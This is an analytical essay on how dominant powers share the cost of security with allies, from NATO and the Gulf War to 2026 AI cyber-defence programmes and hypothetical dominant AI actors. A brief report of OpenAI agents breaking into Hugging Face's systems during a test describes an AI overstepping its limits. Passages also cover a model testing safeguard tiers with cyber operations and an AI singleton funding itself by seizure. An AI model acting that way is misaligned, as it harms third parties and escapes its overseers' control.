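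### Is the balance known well enough?

A hegemon can gain overall and still be "exploited" in Olson's sense, as Big was in the earlier example with income effects. So whether the United States loses overall is a separate question from whether its share of the costs exceeds its share of the benefits.

A break-even calculation is more useful here than a full set of accounts. Posen's figures put the cost of most American commitments, excluding wars, at about 0.7% of GDP a year. If foreign assets and liabilities are each about as large as GDP, the currency privilege is worth about 1% of GDP at Gourinchas and Rey's lower bound and 2.5% at their main estimate. The commitments would pay for themselves if they were responsible for 70% of the privilege at the lower bound, or 28% at the main estimate. About a quarter of RAND's $490 billion, which was about 2.7% of GDP in 2015, would also cover their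 cost.

Nobody has measured what fraction of each U.S. gain depends on the country's security commitments. For the gains from the dollar, the fraction could be close to zero if Drezner is right, but it is large in Pflueger and Yared's model. Another war as costly as Vietnam could outweigh several years of gains. The evidence makes it hard to defend Miran's claim that the United States is a net loser, because that claim requires nearly all the gains to survive without the commitments. But it doesn't establish Norrlöf's claim of a large net gain either.

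The second question is further from being answered because it also requires an estimate of what the allies gain. American protection might be worth a few per cent of GDP to Estonia, or it might be worth the country's independence, and no study of trade or interest rates can settle which. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the United States has been exploited, even in years when it clearly paid more than its proportionate share of NATO's military spending.

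The gains and costs also go to different Americans. Cheap credit benefits the government and homebuyers, and high foreign returns benefit people who own shares. Soldiers bear the risk of entanglement, and factory workers lose most from a strong dollar. A laid-off steelworker in Ohio may be right that American leadership has cost him more than it gave him, even if the country as a whole has gained.

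## Can a dominant power make the others pay?

Even a hegemon that gains from leading would gain more if its allies paid more of the cost. The obvious way to make them pay is to threaten to stop protecting them, but Olson and Zeckhauser thought that such threats are usually weak and that small allies have the better bargaining position.

They gave two reasons, both from Klaus Knorr, an economist at Princeton. A large country values the alliance's forces more highly than a small one does, so it loses more by withholding its own forces. It also has less to gain. If the United States had persuaded Germany to raise its 2025 budget by a quarter, NATO's total would have grown by less than 2%, while Germany was already benefiting from an American budget eight times the size of its own. Mistakes are also hard to reverse. A firm can call off a price war, but a country that lets an enemy overrun its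 allies can't get them back by resuming its spending.

In the earlier example without income effects, Big buys all 20 units of security and Little buys none. If Big could bind itself to buy nothing, Little would buy its stand-alone level of 10. Big would be better off, because it gains more from 10 free units than from 20 that it has to pay for. Little would be about 17 worse off. But Little has no reason to believe a threat by Big to buy nothing. Once Little had bought 10 units, another would be worth nearly 2 to Big and cost only 1, so Big would buy more until the total reached 20. Little therefore buys nothing, because it expects Big to pay for all 20 units.

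### When allies believe the threat

Brian Blankenship, a political scientist at the University of Miami, argues that real allies often fear abandonment. In *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023), he claims great powers can get more out of their allies than the economic theory suggests, but often don't want to. The National Interest published an excerpt from the book as *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*.

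*Achieving Burden-Sharing* (Blankenship 2025) argues that a threat works best if allies think the patron might carry it out, would suffer badly without its help, and trust it to stay once they have paid. Blankenship considers the harm more important than the likelihood, because even a small chance of disaster is worth paying to avoid. Little stands to lose about 17 if Big stays away, so if it thinks there is a 10% chance of that, it should be willing to pay up to 1.7 to remove the risk. Trust matters because an ally has a reason to remain weak if it expects the United States to leave as soon as the ally can defend itself.

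A government that values an alliance can still credibly threaten to leave if somebody else might force it to. In 1970 President Nixon told NATO officials that if the allies did more, American support for keeping troops in Europe would grow. At the time, Senator Mike Mansfield was pressing Congress to bring many of those troops home.

Blankenship (2020), in *Protection's Price*, tested this idea on American alliances from 1950 to 2010. Allies tended to raise their military spending when Congress was pushing for withdrawals. They also spent more if they shared a land border with a common adversary, and less if they were near a sea passage the United States would not want to lose. The number of American troops in a country had no clear effect.

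The result for land borders could reflect either American threats or allies' own fear of attack, because an exposed country would want a larger army whatever Washington said. The result for Congress is better evidence. But Congress pushed hardest around the end of the Vietnam War, when the United States was cutting its forces, so allies may have reacted to the cuts rather than to the threat of more.

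The book also follows four allies through the Cold War. It predicts that the United States will press medium-sized allies hardest, because small ones have little to give and large ones could manage outside the alliance. The table combines the budget figures from *Protection's Price* with Blankenship's summary of the cases in Zeringue (2023).

| Ally | Size | Danger it felt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
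| South Korea, 1964–80 | Medium | High | It paid about 90% of its defence budget by 1975; American aid had covered over 80% until the mid-1960s |
| West Germany, 1961–74 | Large | High | It bought American arms to offset the cost of US troops, and nearly doubled its military budget from 1970 to 1975 |
| Japan, 1964–76 | Large | Low | It spent under 0.9% of GDP for most of the 1960s, then nearly tripled its budget from 1967 to 1975 |
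| Iceland, 1949–60 | Very small | Low | It faced little American pressure |

The pressure on West Germany and Japan was less successful than their defence budgets suggest. Japan's economy grew so fast that its defence burden was slightly lower in 1975 than in 1967, and West Germany's burden rose by only a few tenths of a percentage point in the early 1970s.

South Korea is the most convincing case because the cost clearly moved from the United States to its ally. The United States withdrew a division in 1971 and threatened to withdraw more. Jimmy Carter then promised in his election campaign to remove American ground troops. Opposition in Washington defeated his plan, but according to Blankenship the plan still worried the South Koreans enough to make them raise their defence spending substantially.

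American pressure has also failed. Lyndon Johnson couldn't stop Britain from withdrawing its forces from Asia and the Middle East. Allied military spending fell during much of the early 1980s, when American fear of the Soviet Union was high again. This fits Olson and Zeckhauser's argument, because the more a large ally fears the common enemy, the less it can risk abandoning any other ally.

### Four ways to collect

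Hegemons have collected tribute from other states, payments from host countries toward the cost of troops stationed there, and contributions to particular wars. They have also asked allies to promise to spend more on their own forces.

| Method | Example | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribute | Athens, 431 BC | About 600 talents a year | Athens' total revenue was about 1,000 talents |
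| Host-nation payments | Japan, 2016–19 | $12.6 billion | The Pentagon spent $20.9 billion on its presence there |
| Host-nation payments | South Korea, 2016–19 | $5.8 billion | The Pentagon spent $13.4 billion |
| War contributions | Gulf War, 1990–91 | About $54 billion | The war's extra cost was about $61 billion |
| Spending pledges | European allies and Canada, 2025 | About $230 billion more than at their 2014 defence burden | They spent $574 billion in total |

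Athens led the Delian League, an alliance that Greek cities formed against Persia in 478 BC. Thucydides put the allies' yearly payments at 600 talents, enough to pay the crews of about fifty warships all year round. Many allies chose to send money instead of ships, which enlarged the Athenian navy and left them unable to resist it. When Naxos and Thasos tried to leave, Athens besieged them. By then the league was becoming an empire, and its income depended on fear of the Athenian fleet. After Athens lost much of that fleet in Sicily in 413 BC, many of its allies revolted.

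Japan and South Korea pay voluntarily, under agreements that they renegotiate every few years. The figures in the table come from the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal spending. Japan covered about 38% of the combined cost and South Korea about 30%, but Japan's payments came to less than 0.1% of its GDP. Much of the money is also spent in the host country, on local workers and builders. In 2019 Donald Trump demanded about $5 billion a year from South Korea, roughly five times what it was paying. South Korea refused, and in 2021 it agreed to a 13.9% increase with the Biden administration.

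West Germany paid by buying American military equipment, roughly $1 billion worth under each of a series of two-year agreements in the 1960s. This cost it less than a gift of the same size would have, because it kept the equipment.

The United States was most successful at getting others to pay in the Gulf War, which it fought to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Other countries promised about 88% of the war's extra cost and paid nearly all of what they promised, according to the Defense Department's final report on the war (1992). Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates gave about $37 billion, Japan about $10 billion and Germany over $6 billion. The Gulf states badly needed a war they could not fight alone, and they faced a one-time bill. Threats seem to have helped with Japan. In September 1990 the House of Representatives voted to start withdrawing US troops from Japan unless it paid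 their full cost, and two days later Japan raised its promised contribution from $1 billion to $4 billion.

The allies paid most of the "extra" cost of the war, but that figure leaves out the soldiers' normal pay and most of the cost of building up the forces, which American taxpayers covered.

Spending pledges involve much larger sums, but the hegemon receives almost none of the money because allies spend it on their own forces. The United States saves money only if it then cuts its own forces. It is also unclear how much of the extra $230 billion a year resulted from the pledges.

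### Why did European spending rise after 2014?

Russian aggression, American demands and doubts about American protection all gave the European allies and Canada reasons to spend more, but at different times.

| Period | Rise in their defence burden | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–22 | 0.2 percentage points | Russia annexed Crimea; Trump's first term |
| 2022–24 | Nearly 0.4 points | Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
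| 2024–25 | Nearly 0.4 points | Trump returned to office and briefly cut off help to Ukraine |

The split between the last two periods is an estimate based on the 20% real growth in spending that Airforce Technology (2026) reported for 2025 and on assumed growth of about 1.5% in these countries' economies.

The countries closest to Russia raised their defence spending first. By 2018, Latvia and Lithuania had more than doubled their spending as a share of GDP, to about 2%. Only those two and Poland reached 3.5% in 2025, according to Space War, though later estimates may differ slightly.

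Trump's first term is the best test of whether American demands raise allied defence spending without a new Russian invasion. He criticised the allies publicly, but their real spending grew by only about 3% to 6% a year, and it had started growing before he took office. *Transatlantic Shakedown*, by Jordan Becker and colleagues (2023), compared presidents' public statements with allied spending and found that criticism was at best ineffective and might reduce contributions in the long run.

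The large increases of 2023 and 2024 came before Trump returned to office, so the Russian invasion explains them better. About three-fifths of the rise since 2014 had happened by then.

The timing of the spending increases in 2025 suggests that the United States did more than Russia to bring them about. In March the United States temporarily stopped sending arms and intelligence to Ukraine. Later that month, Germany changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limit. During the spring, Belgium, Spain and Canada found enough money to reach 2% of GDP that year, even though the Russian threat to Spain had not clearly grown since 2022. Part of the three countries' increase may have come from counting more of their existing spending.

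Governments that give in to a demand have reason to pay only the minimum, as Spain did by stopping at 2%. Germany plans to reach 3.5% in 2029, six years before the deadline, which suggests it doubts American protection, fears Russia more, or both. The two motives are hard to separate because losing American protection matters much more when Russia is threatening.

These increases also count somewhat against Blankenship's expectation, made shortly before Trump returned to office, that threats would achieve much less outside eastern Europe. But if the western allies stop at 2%, Blankenship will have been mostly right.

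The United States gave Ukraine almost no new military aid in 2025. According to Germany's Kiel Institute, which tracks aid to Ukraine, European governments raised theirs to about two-thirds above the average of the previous three years. Some of the new money went to the United States, which was now selling some of what it used to give away. By the end of 2025, allies had promised over $4 billion to buy American weapons for Ukraine. European governments replaced far more of the lost aid than the few cents per dollar implied by estimates of free riding within NATO. But those estimates come from regressions that mostly measure reactions to gradual budget changes, not to an ally's withdrawal during a war.

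In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced a review of American forces and bases in Europe that could last until December. The War Department (2026) says the review is meant to create "NATO 3.0", an alliance in which Europe takes primary responsibility for its own defence. Hegseth said that some countries would fail. The review makes a threat of withdrawal easier to believe, but if the United States wants Europe to take over anyway, an ally that spends more can't be sure of keeping its American troops.

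### Could common funding solve the problem?

Hegseth also said that America's "annual NATO dues" would fall if allies failed to meet their spending targets. CSIS suggests that he may have meant payments to NATO's common funds. America pays about $780 million a year into those funds, less than a thousandth of its military spending. Allies can easily believe this threat but have little reason to fear it, because they could replace the American money by raising their own defence budgets by about 0.1%.

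The common funds matter more as an example of marginal cost sharing, the remedy that Olson and Zeckhauser recommended. Members negotiate the percentages, starting from each country's gross national income. NATO's *Cost share arrangements* (2024) set the American and German shares at 15.88% each, Britain's at 10.96% and Montenegro's at 0.03%. The American economy is about six times as large as Germany's. The United States used to pay about 22%, but in 2019 the allies agreed to lower its share after Trump complained about the cost.

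That concession cost little, but it may discourage members from expanding the funds. Suppose Big gets two-thirds of the benefit of shared security but pays only one-third of the cost, while Little pays the rest. At those shares, Big wants 60 units and Little wants 15. If both have to agree, as NATO's members do, they will settle for 15, which is less than the 20 units Big would have bought alone. Marginal cost sharing produces the efficient amount only if each member's share of the cost matches its share of the benefit.

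The common funds remain small. For 2026, NATO (2025) set a civil budget of €528.2 million and a military budget of €2.42 billion, and a separate programme pays for shared infrastructure. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO approves 27 billion euros for fuel infrastructure* (2026) reports that members have raised the ceiling for all common funding to €6.5 billion for 2027, which is less than half a per cent of their 2025 defence spending. They also approved a €27 billion programme to modernise fuel storage and distribution. Projects like this suit common funding because they serve the alliance as a whole and not a single country, as Langford explains in *NATO approves €27bn fuel plan and five-year funding*.

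Extending the scheme to armies and navies would shift large costs from the United States to the other members. At the current percentages, the United States would have paid about $240 billion of the members' 2025 defence spending instead of $980 billion, and the others' bill would have more than doubled. Even if members shared the cost in proportion to GDP, the others would have paid about $130 billion more.

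They would also have to pay for forces they don't control. Belgium would help pay for American aircraft carriers in the Pacific, and Americans would help pay for Greek and Turkish forces that exist partly to guard against each other. As Thomas Schelling pointed out, a country with a 10% share would get ten dollars' worth of forces for every dollar it paid. But it would also have to pay more whenever the alliance raised total spending, and parliaments are reluctant to give up control over their military budgets.

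From 2022, European Union members paid into a shared fund in proportion to their national income, and the fund refunded part of the cost of weapons they sent to Ukraine. But payments needed unanimous approval, and from 2023 Hungary held up about €6.6 billion. Although common funding reduces the incentive to free ride, a member that has a veto and doesn't value the shared good can still block payments.

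### What does a hegemon lose if its allies pay?

Allies that can defend themselves have less reason to do what the hegemon wants. Blankenship (2024) argues in *Managing the Dilemmas of Alliance Burden Sharing* that the United States has protected allies in exchange for military bases, support for its sanctions, and their willingness to hold dollars and forgo nuclear weapons. Olson and Zeckhauser also noted that an ally can bear part of its burden by making policy concessions instead of supplying forces. Defence budgets do not include such contributions.

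In the 1960s France relied less on American protection than West Germany did, and it cooperated less with the United States. France had its own nuclear weapons, and West Germany lay between it and the Soviet army. It left NATO's military command and exchanged large amounts of dollars for gold. West Germany depended on American troops, and in 1967 it promised not to exchange its dollars for gold. The comparison suggests that self-reliance made France less cooperative but doesn't prove it, because French governments also had other reasons to want independence.

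American governments have often asked Europe for larger armies while opposing plans that would let Europe use them without the United States. Madeleine Albright, as secretary of state, objected to any European defence plan that would separate Europe from NATO or duplicate its work. FPRI's *In Conversation with Amb. Doug Lute and Col. Jordan Becker* (2024) describes the same conflict between sharing costs and keeping control in every administration since Eisenhower's. Blankenship therefore regards unequal burden-sharing as partly an American choice. This seems right for large allies such as West Germany and Japan, whose independence worried American officials. It explains less about small allies such as Belgium, which could spend much more and still be unable to defend itself.

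The 2026 review has the same problem. *US to review military force posture in Europe under 'NATO 3.0'* (Gungor, 2026) quotes Hegseth's account that some European allies refused to let American forces use their bases or airspace during the war with Iran. He wants the review to secure such access in future and to make Europe responsible for its own defence, but the second aim would make it easier for allies to refuse access.

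The loss of influence may be modest. Frightened allies still want American help. Poland does, even though it spends a larger share of its GDP on defence than the United States does. Allies with similar interests need less persuading, and the United States can also use access to its market as leverage.

The most serious risk involves nuclear weapons. South Korea began a secret nuclear programme in the 1970s while the United States was reducing its forces there, and Washington had to use threats and promises of protection to stop it. If Europe took over its own conventional defence, the United States might also become less willing to risk a nuclear war over conflicts it no longer controlled.

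## Who pays today for the security that leading AI developers and states supply?

Leading AI developers can threaten to cut off a customer, and can do it within hours. Military hegemons mostly can't make a similar threat to their allies; the United States, for example, would find it hard to stop protecting Belgium. In 2026, two leading AI developers also began to give away or discount something that resembles protection.

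### Access to the strongest models

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Attackers use such flaws to steal data or shut down hospitals, but defenders can repair the flaws if they find them first. Anthropic did not release the model to the public and instead offered it to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

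Over 200 companies and governments had access by June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that those with access included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

Anthropic's rival OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. OpenAI made its largest commitment in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), on the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model it classes as a critical cyber risk.

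| Announced in 2026 | Supplier | Amount | Form | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Up to $100 million | Credits for using Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing participants |
| April | Anthropic | $4 million | Donations | Open-source software foundations |
| August | Anthropic | $35 million | Credits | Organisations that secure open-source software |
| September | OpenAI | $1 billion, mostly over six months | Subsidised access, training and support | Utilities, local governments, small banks and others, starting in the United States |
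| December | OpenAI and Amazon Web Services | Up to $25 million | Cloud credits of $50,000 each | Essential services that use Amazon's cloud |

The December figure comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative*. That amount is enough for 500 organisations and may overlap with the $1 billion.

Only the $4 million is clearly cash. Nearly everything else is the companies' own product, valued at prices they set. If $100 of credits pays for computing that costs the company $40 to supply, the gift costs it $40 when it has idle computers and $100 when it has to turn away a paying customer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* makes a related complaint, that without a list price nobody can tell how large a discount the $1 billion represents.

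The suppliers also get something back. Once their credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million tokens of input to Mythos Preview and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). OpenAI charges verified American government bodies half price for Daybreak Blue and the standard price for Daybreak Red. As The Next Web points out, the subsidy installs OpenAI's models in the systems that run water treatment and regional banking, and some of those utilities and banks will presumably stay on as customers. This is a joint product in Sandler's sense, because the same spending protects a water utility and helps to win its business.

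NATO is one of the heaviest users. It has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. At Anthropic's price for text fed into Mythos Preview, that would cost $7.5 million a month, although OpenAI's models may well be cheaper. NATO seems to be acting as an ordinary buyer rather than a protected ally. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that the head of the NATO agency concerned said studying this use would help it control costs and compare competing products.

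### Who pays for the repairs?

Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. After OpenBSD's maintainers fixed it, anyone could install the repair for free, including people to whom Anthropic would never have given the model.

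Access to the model is therefore a club good, but the repair is close to a public good, except that only users who install it benefit. Those who don't may even be worse off, since attackers can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was.

Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Even if they used all $100 million of Anthropic's credits, the subsidy came to less than $800 per flaw. The count is rough. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), it is based on 33 reports covering only some of the partners, who classified their findings differently, and Anthropic thinks the true number is higher.

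Checking and repairing the flaws takes much more labour, and Anthropic pays for only part of it. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, who had so far patched 75. Across all severities, they had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws, according to figures from Anthropic's dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

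Companies using a publicly available Anthropic model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies fixing their own software. They seem to have the same private motive as Little in the earlier example of the smugglers.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of repairs and of Anthropic's refusal to release details. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Normal disclosure practice explains part of the delay, since maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and many of the reports were only weeks old.

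The quality of the reports matters too, because someone has to spend time checking every false alarm. VulnCheck, a security firm, points out that Anthropic used Claude itself to score how serious the flaws were. Reviewers, mostly from independent firms, checked 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated serious and found that 91% were real but only 62% were serious.

More money for scanning would therefore do less good than more money for repairs. The Next Web remarks that a rural water authority with a better scanner still has the same two engineers. OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme addresses this problem better. TestingCatalog reports that engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits work with maintainers to remove duplicate reports and write patches, and that more than 30 open-source projects have signed up. Hirshleifer's weakest-link argument implies that large software users have a selfish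 reason to fund such work, because their security depends on code that a few volunteers maintain.

### Who can be shut out?

Since October, Anthropic has sorted defenders into three tiers, and its own tests suggest that the barriers between them work fairly well. Its model Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each under each user group's safeguards. The safeguards for users outside the programme blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Those for the lowest tier blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Those for the middle tier blocked none, and the model completed 34.

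The highest tier is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits this tier to 25 people per organisation and says that Anthropic reviews every applicant together with the US government. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

A supplier can also share the benefit without giving customers direct access to the model. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), some customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches from the model's scans but can't give it their own instructions. Anthropic bills the scans as normal usage.

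Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Access is a club good, so a bank that wants it has to persuade Anthropic and cannot free-ride as it could on a public good.

The American government can also shut out the club's members. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and its more restricted public version Fable 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, such as Cisco, kept the older preview, but ENISA lost its access.

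After two weeks, Washington let some "trusted" American firms regain access, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access worldwide a few days later, after the government relaxed the controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

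Most of the cost fell on Anthropic, which lost sales, and on its customers, many of them American. This differs from withdrawing troops from Germany, where the government that makes the threat also commands the troops. A state that can cut off its allies at a private company's expense has less reason to hesitate.

ENISA later used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the fixes are public. Having a second supplier reduces the first one's power to exclude others, but it doesn't reduce Washington's, because both companies are American. OpenAI has also given access to the French, German and Polish cyber agencies and offered it to Ukraine. In November, Anthropic opened a newer model, Mythos 5.2, to American public bodies (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

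### How long does exclusion last?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so its developer cannot exclude anyone from using it.

By that estimate, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview around August 2026. The estimate is for general ability, so the lag in hacking skill could be shorter or longer. If it is also about four months, the usual 90 days for repairing a flaw before publication would leave everyone about one month to install the repair before attackers have an equally good tool.

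The supplier's bargaining power fades on the same schedule. A bank that refuses to pay for this spring's best model can run a similar one by autumn for the price of the computing. It can't get the newest model that way, so club members are paying for a head start of a few months, which the supplier has to keep renewing.

### Chips for allies

A downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best AI chips. Chips are private goods, since a chip in Abu Dhabi is no use to anyone in Warsaw unless its owner rents it out. The United States therefore doesn't face the free-rider problem that Olson described, and it mostly lets its companies sell the chips at a profit.

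The United States also attaches conditions to its chip exports. In a May 2025 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it was building at home with American chips. That November, the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements.

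The export programme that President Trump ordered in July 2025 comes closest to a gift. It offers foreign buyers packages of American chips, models and services, with government loans and guarantees to help pay for them. American taxpayers lose money only if the government charges less for the loans than the risk justifies. The United States is therefore acting much more like Conybeare's hegemon, which charges for access, than like Kindleberger's, which pays for everybody.

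### Tests that anyone can read

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models and publishes many of its results. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. British taxpayers paid for that test, and officials in Ottawa or Jakarta can read the result for free. The developers also contribute by giving the institute access to their models.

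Britain pays far more than its share of the cost of government AI security institutes. Its AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American counterpart in 2024, and Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years. Relative to GDP, Britain was spending more than fifty times as much as the United States.

Olson and Zeckhauser's model predicts that the United States would pay more than Britain, because it has the larger economy and most of the leading developers. Hirshleifer's model of best-shot goods fits better, if one good test is enough for everyone. Britain also had private reasons to pay, such as gaining influence over the rules for an industry it doesn't lead.

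The comparison is limited because the American figure leaves out testing by intelligence agencies and the military, which may be much larger, and because budgets may have changed since. Governments may also be unwilling to rely on another country's tests for their own security, in which case one country's good test would not be enough for the others.

### The cost of holding back

A developer that delays a dangerous model loses sales, while everyone shares the added safety. How much safety the delay adds depends on how far behind the developer's rivals are.

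A pause by a leading developer is more useful, and hurts the developer less, when its lead is longer. Suppose the leader pauses for three months and its nearest rival doesn't. If the rival is one month behind, the dangerous model arrives one month later than it otherwise would, and the leader ends up two months behind. If the rival is six months behind, the model arrives three months later, and the leader is still three months ahead.

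Anthropic seems to have reasoned in a similar way. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, so that it now pledges to pause when safeguards are inadequate only if it holds a significant lead. This fits the idea that only a dominant member will supply the good alone, although Olson's large member supplies it because it values the good most. Here the leader pauses only if nobody else is close enough to spoil the result, because restraint is nearly a weakest-link good. Epoch AI's four-month lag would roughly limit what any closed developer could achieve by pausing alone.

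Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, though it expected others to catch up soon. It waited about two months before releasing Fable 5, which blocked risky cyber work. But it was charging some users in the meantime or planning to, and it got a lot of publicity, which Schneier called a "fantastic PR move". OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. A developer in that position has to protect itself from lawsuits and regulators as well as protect the public.

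The theory fits September's events less well. Anthropic unilaterally committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was clearly dominant, yet OpenAI pledged to match the commitment rather than free ride on it.

Working with evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than pausing. It takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks, but it may reassure investors, which matters because both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. The developers have therefore accepted evaluators voluntarily, even though the group has no dominant member, while Anthropic has made pausing depend on having a lead.

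## Would a dominant AI actor bear rising costs alone?

No state, firm or AI system pursuing its own goals is dominant in AI yet, and a lead of about four months doesn't make anyone a hegemon. Claims about the costs a dominant AI actor would bear therefore have to rest on models and on comparisons with earlier hegemons.

### What could each actor supply?

A state with a decisive lead in AI would be the dominant AI actor most like past hegemons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military dominance it might reach. With "subnuclear dominance", it could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, for example by using a cyberweapon to wreck their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps because its AI had located all their nuclear submarines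 and mobile missile launchers.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a still more complete form of dominance, the singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation. A singleton could be a world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, one that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work.

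| Actor | What it might supply | Who would benefit | Where the money would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Deterrence, cyber defence, early warning of epidemics | Its allies, and in part everyone | Taxes at home, sales, payments from allies |
| Firm | Defensive models, software repairs | Its customers, and anyone who installs the repairs | Sales and investors |
| AI system | Prevention of war and of rival AI systems | Whoever lives under it, if they want that order | Its own production, trade or seizure |

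Bostrom suggests that people might hardly notice a ruling AI in daily life, with the AI enforcing a few background conditions such as security while people ran everything else. But an AI has a reason to keep the peace among humans only if it cares about them or if their wars would interfere with its goals.

### Who would pay for the protection?

Suppose a state's AI can detect a man-made virus anywhere in the world early enough to stop an epidemic. The state wants to protect its own people, and because an epidemic abroad would soon reach them, it has to protect other countries too. A second system would add almost nothing to the first, which makes early warning a best-shot good. The state provides it for its own sake, and the other countries pay nothing.

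A supplier can charge for protection delivered as a service, such as a defensive model running on its own computers, because that protection is a club good. American policy leans towards selling. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes the government's aim as "establishing global dominance through technology exports".

How much the supplier can charge depends on competition. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from Forethought, imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. A single seller of such advice could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several firms competed, the factory owners might keep most of them. Open models would also limit prices, a problem that 80,000 Hours raises in an interview with the policy researcher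 Anton Leicht. A firm that dominated through sales would therefore be more likely to overcharge its customers than to subsidise them.

Preventing a dangerous AI from escaping human control is a harder case, because a single careless developer could build one. AI Impacts (2016) applied economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods to friendly AI. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) argues that safety requires broad cooperation, but that leading states and developers must still be accountable for their disproportionate power.

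If every developer has to be careful, safety is a weakest-link good, and even the largest actor can't supply it just by being careful itself. A dominant actor could change this by finding and stopping careless projects elsewhere. One effective police force might be enough for the whole world, which would make safety something closer to a best-shot good. The dominant actor would then pay for the policing, while others would pay nothing but would give up some of their AI projects. Whether the dominant actor still bears the burden alone depends on how much those projects were worth.

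An AI system could end up in the same position as a generous hegemon while acting only out of self-interest. If it prevented nuclear war just to protect its data centres, it would bear the whole cost, and billions of people would benefit without contributing.

### Would cheaper protection cost less?

AI might make protection much cheaper, but a dominant actor's spending would also depend on how much more protection it bought. Suppose an actor buys 20 units of security at a cost of 1 each, as Big Atlantis did, and AI then cuts the unit cost to 0.1. The actor buys more until another unit is worth only 0.1 to it, so its spending depends on how fast the value of another unit falls as the total, G, grows.

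| Value of another unit falls in proportion to | Units bought | Spending | Actor's gain from the lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/G² | about 63 | about 6 | about 27 |
| 1/G | 200 | 20 | about 46 |
| 1/√G | 2,000 | 200 | 180 |

The last column includes the extra security as well as any money saved. The actor gains most in the bottom row, where its spending rises tenfold, so higher spending alone isn't a sign of strain.

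If an ally values every unit half as much as the dominant actor does and can also buy units at 0.1, it buys nothing, because at each of these totals another unit is worth 0.1 to the dominant actor and only 0.05 to the ally. The dominant actor therefore pays the full cost in all three rows, although that cost rises in only one of them.

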